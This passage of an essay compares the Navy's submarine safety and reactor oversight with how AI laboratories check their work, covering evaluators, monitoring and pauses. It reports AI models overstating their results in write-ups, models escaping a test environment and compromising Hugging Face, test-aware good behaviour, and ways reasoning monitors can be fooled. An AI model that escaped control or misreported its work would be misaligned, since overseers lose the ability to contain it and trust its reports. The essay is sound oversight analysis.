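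For every certified part, the Navy requires *objective quality evidence*, meaning recorded facts, based on measurement or test, showing that the part met its requirement. Examples are weld forms, pressure-test results and the signature of the person who did the work. Without this evidence the Navy will not certify the part, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". At the valve factory, a technician who held a valve at full pressure for an hour but forgot to record the test would have to repeat it.

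Reviewers who did not do the work check the records, which the Navy keeps for the life of the submarine. Each time workers open a certified system for repair, they must produce new evidence before the boat can dive normally again. This makes drift harder to hide, because a technician who shortens a test must either leave a gap in the record or falsify it.

Three separate offices share control:

| Office | Responsibility |
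|---|---|
| Programme manager | Delivers the submarine, including its cost and schedule, and must follow the standards |
| Technical authority | Sets the standards and decides whether to allow a departure from them |
| Safety and quality assurance office | Runs SUBSAFE and audits everyone who does SUBSAFE work |

Before a new or overhauled submarine starts sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official in front of the other two offices. Any of the three can stop the process over an unresolved problem, and the official must hear dissenting opinions. At NASA, by contrast, the shuttle's booster manager could waive a launch constraint on his own hardware.

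Auditors examine a sample of the work on each submarine before certifying it. They also visit shipyards, contractors, the fleet and Navy headquarters to see whether their procedures can produce sound work. Between shipyard visits, crews and maintenance staff inspect critical equipment at set intervals, and headquarters tracks the dates to prevent missed inspections.

The yearly training includes a video about *Thresher* and a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. The Navy uses this training to slow the kind of forgetting that led the valve factory to stop its test.

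### Complacency without a disaster

SUBSAFE practices still began to erode. In 1984, when no certified submarine had sunk in 21 years, the Navy ordered a full evaluation of the program, and the following year it set up the independent safety office. Audits found discrepancies, and several certified components failed. A group of senior engineers then investigated further, with added urgency after the *Challenger* accident, and found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success" and staff who had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements.

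The Navy reached this conclusion from audits and minor failures, while NASA learned of its problem by losing a shuttle. Sullivan, however, helped to run the programme he was describing.

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026), which covers three Virginia-class attack submarines, provides more recent and more independent evidence. In June 2023 auditors from one submarine's squadron rated the submarine's SUBSAFE programme below standards and listed six deficiencies, which the crew traced to their causes and corrected. In 2024 and 2025 auditors from headquarters made 15 recommendations to the office that manages attack submarines, and by April 2026 the office had dealt with 14. The remaining recommendation concerned the office's failure to keep certain numbered records properly, a notable gap because the programme depends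 on records.

The inspector general judged the oversight effective. The failing grade supports that view because it shows that auditors do reject a crew's work. But the evaluators relied on documents and interviews, and they read only four repair files from two of the submarines, because the third had gone to sea with its files aboard. The evaluation covered maintenance but not the construction of new submarines.

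### Naval Reactors

A separate organization, Naval Reactors, is responsible for all the nuclear plants in submarines and aircraft carriers, from research and design through operation to disposal. It belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded it in the late 1940s and ran it until 1982.

The director of Naval Reactors, a four-star admiral, serves for eight years. Managers who rush a design can often expect someone else to be in charge when the fault appears, but a director who serves that long is more likely to have to deal with it. The program also stations its own representatives at shipyards and laboratories. They report directly to headquarters, so a contractor's managers can't filter what the director hears, whereas Boeing's managers could filter what reached the FAA.

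After the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, the director of Naval Reactors described its safety culture to Congress (Bowman 2003, *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*). The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had studied Naval Reactors as a model for NASA. The board reported that Naval Reactors had never had a reactor accident, that its leaders sought out minority opinions, and that it recorded the reason for every technical requirement. The valve factory's software team needed such a record when a developer deleted the two-second wait.

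A reactor's safety record can show no accidents even when the submarine is lost. *Thresher*'s reactor shut down without an accident, but the shutdown left the boat without the power it needed to climb.

SUBSAFE divides authority among three offices, while the director of Naval Reactors both develops the reactors and judges whether they are safe. Dividing authority is therefore not essential to lasting verification. In both programmes, though, the person who can relax a technical standard does not have to sell the product or deliver the submarine on time.

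### Steel and welds

Several faults in submarine parts passed through these checks or came to light by other means.

Bradken's foundry in Tacoma is the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarine hulls. According to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), the foundry's director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches over 32 years. These were about half the castings the foundry made for the Navy, and the steel went into 30 submarines. The Everett Herald's *Feds* reported that Thomas told an investigator she might have done it because one test, at a very low temperature, was "a stupid requirement". A judge sentenced her to 30 months in prison.

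The Navy had not discovered the fraud when a metallurgist training to succeed Thomas noticed suspicious results in 2017. Bradken told the Navy about them but then made misleading statements suggesting that the discrepancies were not fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). By 2022 the Navy had spent nearly $14 million assessing the parts.

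Objective quality evidence depends on the honesty of the person who records it. An auditor looking for missing test results at Bradken would have found a complete set. Retesting a few castings would have worked much better. If half the castings had falsified results and the Navy had retested one at random each year, it would have had a 97 per cent chance of finding one within five years, assuming every falsified casting would have failed the new test. The repeat measurements in Gujarat provided this kind of check.

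None of the 30 submarines has sunk, but the tests guard against rare events such as collisions, so the steel may never have faced conditions that would expose a weakness. The Navy still monitors some of the parts. The absence of sinkings also shows that the hulls have enough margin to tolerate some steel certified on false evidence, but it doesn't show that the test records are reliable.

In September 2024 HII, which owns the Newport News shipyard in Virginia, disclosed that some welders had knowingly broken welding procedures. Fabey reported in *Shipbuilders, US Navy to assess amount of rework needed* that about two dozen of 1,700 welders had skipped preheating the metal or not heated it long enough. Other workers came forward, and some of the welders reported themselves.

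The faulty welds were on two submarines and an aircraft carrier already in service. Dujardin reported in *Navy ramps up large-scale investigation into welding work at Newport News Shipbuilding* that the Navy did not consider the welds a safety problem and was examining 23 more ships joint by joint. HII's *2025 Annual Report* states that the company was still working with the Navy to determine the extent of the problem and could not predict the outcome.

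gCaptain's *Did Sabotage Stall the Navy's Newest Nuclear Aircraft Carrier* reports earlier, similar trouble at the yard. The table lists these cases alongside the faults in SUBSAFE's own procedures.

| Fault | Who found it |
|---|---|
| Complacency within SUBSAFE, mid-1980s | Navy auditors and a senior review group |
| Wrong filler metal in submarine welds, 2007 | The Navy |
| False inspection reports at Newport News, 2009 | The inspector, who admitted to them |
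| False steel tests at Bradken, 2017 | The metallurgist due to replace the culprit |
| Skipped preheating at Newport News, 2024 | Welders and their colleagues |
| Six SUBSAFE deficiencies on one submarine, 2023 | The squadron's auditors |

Navy staff found weak procedures and one wrong material. In the three cases where somebody had knowingly broken a rule, the information came from people inside the company. The Navy's training may have made workers willing to report violations, but it took 32 years for anyone at Bradken to do so.

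### Late submarines

The Navy is now under severe pressure to build submarines faster. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) cites a Navy review that found Virginia-class submarines 24 to 36 months late and the first Columbia-class missile submarine 12 to 16 months late. In June 2025 the Navy's acting chief expected the first Columbia-class submarine in March 2029 and told senators, "We are trying desperately to claw back that schedule," according to Exchange Monitor (2025). Axios' *First Columbia-class sub delivery expected in 2028* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the expected date had moved up to 2028. In July the Navy gave the same industry more work, awarding $76.6 billion for 14 submarines, according to Ceder's *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines* (2026).

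Finished submarines are also waiting for maintenance. *15,000 operational days lost due to US submarine maintenance delays, GAO finds* (Peck, 2026) puts the cost of supporting idle submarines and their crews over ten years at $3.4 billion, or about $227,000 per lost day. *Some Navy subs are waiting years for shipyard work* (Williams, 2026) gives the same lost time as 41 ship-years.

Some of that idle time probably comes from keeping the checks. A submarine needs periodic inspections to stay cleared for normal diving, and only a shipyard can do some of them. When the yards fall behind, the Navy can leave a submarine in port or relax the inspection rule. Part of the $3.4 billion may be the cost of keeping the rule, whereas at Davis-Besse the regulator let the reactor keep running.

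The workforce is also changing. HII hired about 8,000 people in 2025, when it employed about 44,000. New staff know *Thresher* only through training, and experienced workers are often the most likely to notice a colleague's shortcut. In 2003 Sullivan already worried that downsizing would leave the Navy with too few engineers to oversee submarine construction and repair.

A reorganization could affect the separation between technical and programme offices. In February 2026 the Senate confirmed Vice Admiral Robert Gaucher to a new post overseeing non-nuclear production of Virginia- and Columbia-class submarines, according to the Naval Submarine League's *New Navy Sub Czar, Air Boss Confirmed by Senate* (2026). He answers to the deputy defence secretary. GovConWire (2026) reports that his authority covers construction, contracting and technical decisions. The Navy announced that executives in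 such posts would have direct authority over both technical functions and programme offices.

Putting one person in charge may shorten delays by settling disputes faster. But if that person also gained the power to approve departures from SUBSAFE standards, the official responsible for delivering the submarines could also accept their faults. The announcements do not mention such a change. Naval Reactors seems better protected, since its director keeps a separate post and USNI News' *Pentagon Wants 3-Star Sub Czar to Lead All New Construction Programs* describes the new manager as working with the director.

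### Why the checks survived

Four conditions could explain why the Navy's checks lasted. NASA's shuttle programme is a rough test of them, because it was also a government programme that put its own people at risk.

| Condition | Navy submarines | NASA's shuttle | Could a commercial firm copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer is also the user | Yes, the Navy's own sailors dive in them | Yes, its own astronauts flew it | Partly |
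| No rival seller | Yes, two builders share the work | Yes | Not alone |
| A bounded hazard | Yes, flooding for SUBSAFE and reactor accidents for Naval Reactors | No, many different systems could destroy it | Often |
| Protected authority over standards | Yes | No, safety staff depended on the projects they checked | Yes, with effort |

The first two conditions probably help, but they are not enough, because NASA met both and still lost two shuttles. The Navy bears nearly all the harm if a submarine sinks, and designers and senior managers routinely go on sea trials. HII bears much less, because the government generally covers its losses from nuclear work, but the agencies that oversee that work can fine the company or shut it down. HII and General Dynamics, the only US builders of nuclear submarines, work together on both current classes, so neither can win Navy orders by testing less.

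The other two conditions separate the Navy from NASA more clearly. Flooding is dangerous in the same way in every submarine, so engineers can list the parts that matter and write firm standards for them. Protected authority lets somebody defend those standards when a delivery is late. Two programmes are too few to prove the point, and they differ in other ways. The Navy builds many similar submarines and keeps them for decades, whereas NASA flew a handful of shuttles that were still partly experimental.

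A commercial firm could copy much of this. It could list the few failures that must never reach a customer and demand signed test records for the parts that prevent them. Retesting a random sample would address the weakness that Thomas exploited. The firm could also give the power to grant exceptions to an engineer with a long contract, a separate budget and no sales target. Retelling one bad failure to all staff every year would cost very little.

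A firm could not remove its rivals, so if it accepted the Navy's delays while they shipped, it would lose sales, as in the earlier example of the four-week test. Firms can avoid this if a large customer imposes the same checks on all of them, as the Navy does through its contracts with private suppliers. They may also share an interest in checking if one firm's failure frightens every firm's customers. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* notes that when Boeing wanted to build a commercial airline industry after the Second World War, so many planes crashed that only 20 per cent of the public was willing to fly.

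The engineer's protection would also be weaker than the Navy's, because a company's board could end it at its next meeting. Naval Reactors' structure rests on a 1982 executive order that Congress later wrote into law, so an admiral whose submarine is behind schedule cannot change it.

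## What AI laboratories check now, and what the race does to it

The Navy can refuse a submarine whose test records are incomplete, whereas an AI laboratory's customers get a model and, usually, a report written by the laboratory. Most of the checks behind that report are voluntary. The US guidance on how banks should check their models might have offered a standard, but it excludes generative AI.

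Laboratories rely mainly on five practices to keep their work checked or understandable.

| Practice | Main costs | Who can tell whether a laboratory keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| People review AI-written code and experiments | Researchers' time | Staff, and outsiders with similar access |
| Models write out their reasoning in readable form, and people or other models read it | Computing power, and training methods the laboratory has to give up | Staff, and the few outsiders who see the raw text |
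| Researchers study a model's internal activity before release (interpretability) | Specialists' time and delay | Anyone can read a published study, but only staff know what it left out |
| Tests before release | Delay | Anyone can read published results, but only testers know how long they had |
| Outside evaluators | Staff time, delay and the risk of leaking secrets | Anyone, if the evaluators may publish their terms |

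### When a model reports its own results

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had no prior exposure to the human method, achieved 15 per cent and 2 per cent of its gain after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models that had prior exposure to the method did better but still did not fully solve the task.

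Epoch AI could see the shortfall because it had the human method for comparison. A laboratory working on a new question has no such comparison, so somebody has to rerun the experiment or read the code and data. Suppose a laboratory's agents produce 200 write-ups a month, 20 of them overstated, and a researcher needs half a day to check one. Checking them all would occupy about five people full time. Checking a random 20 would take one person ten days and have nearly a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one overstated write-up. The laboratory would probably learn that it had a problem, but on average 18 of the 20 overstated write-ups would still go into later work.

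Asking staff for their impressions is a poor substitute. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, judged that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR criticized the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and pointed out that its own earlier research had found people's answers to similar surveys hard to calibrate.

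### Code, reasoning and internal activity

Now that AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code, reviewers have far more to read. Anthropic and Google have published the share of their code that AI writes, but those figures do not measure how carefully people read it. Anthropic's reviews at the time missed the bugs behind its past incidents, but that does not show whether human review has become weaker. Figures for the share of AI-written changes that a person read, and the time spent on each, would be much more useful.

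Many models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. A reader can often see from it why a model chose an experiment, which may not be clear from the finished code. Monitoring this text takes a lot of computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI is absorbing the cost instead of charging customers. At 20%, a laboratory that spends $100 million running its models would spend another $20 million monitoring them.

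Less obviously, a laboratory may have to give up useful training methods to keep a model's reasoning readable. Kirchner and colleagues found that rewarding only correct answers made solutions hard to follow, and rewarding reasoning that looks good could produce text that persuades readers without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Customers would be slow to notice either problem, because companies usually show them at most a summary of the reasoning.

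Recent evidence suggests that monitoring is increasing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) lists three responses to recent risks: wider monitoring of reasoning, more secure research environments, and more alignment research. OpenAI has also agreed to let some outside evaluators read raw reasoning.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal activity represents. Before a release, they might look for signs that the model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. Anthropic reported work of this kind when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Goodfire, one of the outside organizations now working at OpenAI, specializes in the field. But readers can't tell from a published study how long the researchers had, so a laboratory could halve the effort and few people would know.

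### Less time, and a clause about rivals

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers just days to examine its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient. That is possible, since the company had sped up its alignment work before. But some dangerous abilities take time to find, and automated tests check only for those someone has already thought of.

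Warnings can also arrive when they are hardest to act on. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team told Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone create biological weapons if it lacked the right safeguards. The model was days from release, and competitors were rushing out their own models.

Even a long test of the finished model would miss some dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Apollo Research, a safety laboratory that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much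 earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Both points matter more when research is automated, because a model can start doing a laboratory's research long before customers see it.

The companies' written rules leave room for judgement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), an internal group of leaders recommends the safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The people responsible for the launch date can therefore overrule those who recommend the safeguards, which the Navy's submarine safety programme does not allow.

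The 2025 framework also says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding a similar model protects few people and loses a careful company its customers. This argument works best for misuse, where one more source of the same help adds little. It does not apply to a model that might escape its developers' control, since each such model is a separate danger. The clause also lets the least careful serious competitor influence everyone else's standard, and a second company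 with the same clause could then cite the first company's adjustment. The public announcement is the most valuable condition because outsiders can check it.

OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, which commits it not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold partly by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including tests that only approximate the danger. This lets the company allow for a test that worked badly, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to say that the company broke its rule. The framework covers models OpenAI has released, but those it uses internally only "in some cases", so it may not cover a model that does research for the company and is never released.

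Anthropic's August 2026 risk report prompted a related criticism from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he wrote that a company should honour its thresholds even when it thinks a particular case should not count, because people rushing towards a release will find reasons to make exceptions. He accepts that rules must sometimes loosen, since nobody would write strict ones otherwise, but he would set a much higher bar for loosening them when a release is pending.

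One recent test did delay a product. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. The delay is better evidence that the company's tests can be trusted than a long list of tests that every model passed, because outsiders have little reason to trust tests that never delay anything.

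### Pauses and review gates

In August, OpenAI paused many research workloads until they met a new security standard. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the rules that followed. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

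The review before staff use matters most for automated research, because a fault is still easy to contain before the model starts writing the company's code and running its experiments. The review's value depends on what the reviewers require. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) on their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, as in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in other industries. So the company has a review in place but is still working out what a model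 should need to pass it.

It is unclear how much the pause cost OpenAI. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that earlier in September the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Chips that stop training a new model can serve existing customers, so such a company may lose less revenue by pausing than it seems to, but it still loses time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed a joint pause with rival laboratories, which would remove that disadvantage, but Siddiqui notes that agreement might be difficult.

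Anthropic went further on 30 November. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company said it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief could use to run a copy. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said no incident had prompted it.

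The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Six weeks has so little effect because Anthropic is postponing only one training run while its other research continues. By January it should have better methods to use in that run, and so recover most of the lost time.

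Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period of 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland's group expects this to have a larger effect, if developers kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over its own development:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
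| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges, and the longer period assumes that developers apply it to every small improvement from January 2027. Unlike a single delay, a wait applied to each model adds up because every generation of AI researchers starts late. The wait also gives people time to examine a new model before it changes anything else.

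The estimates measure how long capabilities are delayed, but Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks to improve security and alignment. If it does improve them, the pause will have been worth more than a delay of two or three days, though outsiders will find that hard to judge. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that staff would probably expose a sham. That is a real safeguard, but it depends on the courage of a few employees. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could answer the question more directly.

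The delay is still some evidence against the bleakest reading of the race model, in which a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions. But OpenAI had lost time to its own pauses that autumn, so Anthropic gave up less by waiting than it would have in the summer. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said of OpenAI's August pause that pacing should give a laboratory enough time to meet a safety standard rather than impose a fixed delay. Amodei's "at least" leaves room to extend the delay, and the test will come in January if the security work is unfinished.

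### Evaluators inside the building

Both companies have also given outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it could not publish all its safety-relevant information because some would help malicious users or competitors, but that evaluators could see the evidence and report their conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's evaluators. Unlike the Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX, these evaluators do not work for the company they assess.

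The terms differ a good deal. The details for OpenAI come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | A six-week pilot |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed parts of training, evaluation and internal use | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, past transcripts |
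| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic may redact non-public information | Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI pays for the computing and must approve the staff who come in. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

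The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious limit. A laboratory can use its strongest model for research before releasing it, so the public would learn least about the models that matter most for automated research. The board committee will learn about them, but it is part of the organization being assessed.

On 12 September Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but the November agreements do not do so, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz also thinks that OpenAI deserves credit for choosing credible organizations when nobody was forcing it to act. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

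This sequence tests Amodei's belief in a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice pushes others to copy it. He says that when recruits turn down other companies and tell them they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. The pressure did work here, since Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's. But it influenced the announcement more than the terms, which few recruits or customers will read. Buyers had the same problem with tested valves, and this suggests that rivals compete on safety to the extent that outsiders can see it.

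Even generous access does not guarantee that the public learns much. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say which of its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

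Earlier reviews had lost much less to redaction. Writing for METR about its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato listed redactions of some longer extracts of reasoning and a few details, and said none had affected the conclusions. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. As evaluators see more material, a larger share of it is secret.

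Competition explains much of this. A rival would want to copy evidence about how a laboratory speeds up its research, so the laboratory has more to hide as the race gets closer. Anthropic's reason for redacting may be sincere, and publishing the details could make the race faster, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the question where they could most use the evidence. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

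Outside evaluation also needs money that does not come from the laboratories. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 to pay for risk assessments and other research. That may be enough for a few teams, but it is small compared with the budgets of the companies they assess.

Government checks give outsiders even less information. In August, Axios reported that both companies had to go through a voluntary federal review whose details the government had not released.

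### Shareholders and departures

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest stock-market listing on record, and OpenAI is preparing to list. A listed company has to explain slower growth to investors, who can see its revenue much more easily than the quality of its code review. OpenAI's decision to absorb its monitoring costs will look like a weakness in its accounts even if the monitoring works.

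Anthropic has some protection from investor pressure. According to Fortune, public shareholders have almost no control over the company, and a trust elects most of its board, with trustees who are barred from directly owning its stock. Investors therefore cannot vote out directors who approve a delay, but they can sell their shares, which would make the company's next fundraising more expensive and reduce the value of any stock its employees own. The new shareholders did not prevent the six-week delay, which Amodei announced 11 days after the listing, but one decision made that early is not enough to show how the company will behave after a bad year.

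Several people who worked on safety have left OpenAI, including its head of ethics and several senior alignment staff, The Next Web reported in August, citing Axios. According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed.

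Robinson's criticism deserves more weight than an outsider's because his job gave him an unusually good view of how OpenAI's checks compared with its published account of them. His departure is harder to interpret, since people leave for many reasons and an unhappy employee may be wrong about the company. OpenAI's reply also has support, because the company had by then paused its most advanced training and held back a model. Both could be right if the company acts firmly after an incident and carelessly between incidents. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, thought OpenAI's August effort looked genuine, but he told Axios that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned.

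## How far the precedents apply to AI laboratories

AI laboratories face much the same pressures as the firms and agencies that let their checks weaken, but they make a different kind of product. The table compares the laboratories with the main cases on six features that could affect whether a check lasts.

| Case | Speed of feedback | Can the harm be undone? | Who bears the harm | Rivals | Independent regulator | Written standard |
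|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle | Minor damage in weeks, disaster in years | No | Crews and NASA | None | No | Detailed |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 19 months from approval to the first crash | No | Passengers and crews | One large one | Yes, but it delegated | Detailed |
| Davis-Besse | Years | Corroded steel yes, a meltdown no | Neighbours and the owner | Few direct ones | Yes | Detailed |
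| Cancer drugs | Years | No | Patients and insurers | Several | Yes | Detailed |
| Banks before 2008 | Years, then days | Partly | Shareholders, then the public | About a dozen | Yes | General |
| Web software | Minutes to days | Usually | Users and the firm | Many | Rarely | Informal |
| Navy submarines | Years | No | The Navy's own crews | Two builders that share the work | Separate offices within the Navy | Detailed |
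| AI laboratories | Minutes for broken code, unknown for a wrong safety claim | Code yes, an escaped or stolen model no | The laboratory, its customers and possibly everyone | A few, months apart | Only in part | Still forming |

The speed of feedback and the reversibility of harm explain more of the pattern than competition or regulation does. NASA had no rival and still lost two shuttles, and checks weakened in the aircraft, reactor, drug and bank cases despite regulators. Web companies gave up written specifications and mostly did well, because faults appeared quickly and engineers could reverse the changes that caused them. Where results took years to appear, checks weakened in every case except the Navy's, where officials with protected authority upheld a detailed standard aimed at a few known hazards. With only seven cases, other explanations would fit about as well.

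Some mistakes in a laboratory's work come to light much sooner than others. If an agent breaks the company's website, engineers know within minutes and restore the old version. If an agent recommends a training method that doesn't work, the next large training run may expose the mistake months later. But a laboratory that wrongly concludes that a model will not act against its users might find out only after the model has spread, and might never trace the harm to the mistake. The software precedent therefore fits much of a laboratory's code, but its safety claims are closer to the shuttle and cancer drug cases.

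### Where laboratories are worse placed

NASA's engineers could compare a damaged O-ring with a design that allowed no damage. AI laboratories have few requirements that firm, so they may never adopt some checks. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". An auditor looking for departures from the rules would not detect a missing safeguard if no rule required it.

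Standards usually improve through failures, and AI laboratories have had few to learn from. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025. Suppose a laboratory releases four models a year, one model in 20 is dangerous, and its test catches every dangerous one. The test will flag a model about once every five years. There is a 66 per cent chance that it will flag none in the first two years, in which case nobody could tell its results from those of a test that catches nothing.

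The harm could be widespread as well as delayed. CrowdStrike's faulty file did so much damage because the company sent the same copy to all its customers at once. A model with a hidden flaw would also reach all its users at once, and if it did research, the flaw could affect later models.

Work at AI laboratories also changes faster. NASA took about four years to get used to damaged rings. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development led by Claude grew at least 26-fold between February and August 2026, so a review process designed in February soon had far more AI-led work to cover. One advantage of this speed is that the people who wrote a rule will often still be there when somebody proposes to drop it.

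The most serious difference is in expertise. Before the *Challenger* and 737 MAX disasters, people inside Thiokol and Boeing raised the right concerns, but managers or colleagues set them aside. A laboratory whose models do research that its staff cannot follow may have nobody who can raise such concerns.

### Where laboratories are better placed

A laboratory is the first user of its own automated research. If its agents overstate a result, the laboratory wastes computing time on a method that doesn't work. Unlike a garage that passes a polluting car, it bears most of the harm itself, which gives it a real incentive to check. But UBS failed to check even though it bore its own losses. The incentive is also weaker for safety claims, because a false claim that a model is safe lets the laboratory release it sooner, whereas a false claim that a method makes models more capable costs the laboratory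 money.

Software tests are easy to repeat. Inspectors examined only a small share of *Thresher*'s pipe joints, whereas a laboratory can rerun thousands of automated tests overnight. Outsiders can rerun them too, and independent retesting would probably have exposed the falsified steel tests at the Bradken foundry.

AI can also reduce the work of checking. On 20 November 2026 a Stanford mathematician, Ravi Vakil, posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. It claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) records that readers using AI models reported problems within hours. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), about 90 people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every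 step. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

### A proof that nobody had read

On the same day, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis. He had found the proof with Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean with no paper. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, notes that only one of its roughly 175,000 files contained any comments.

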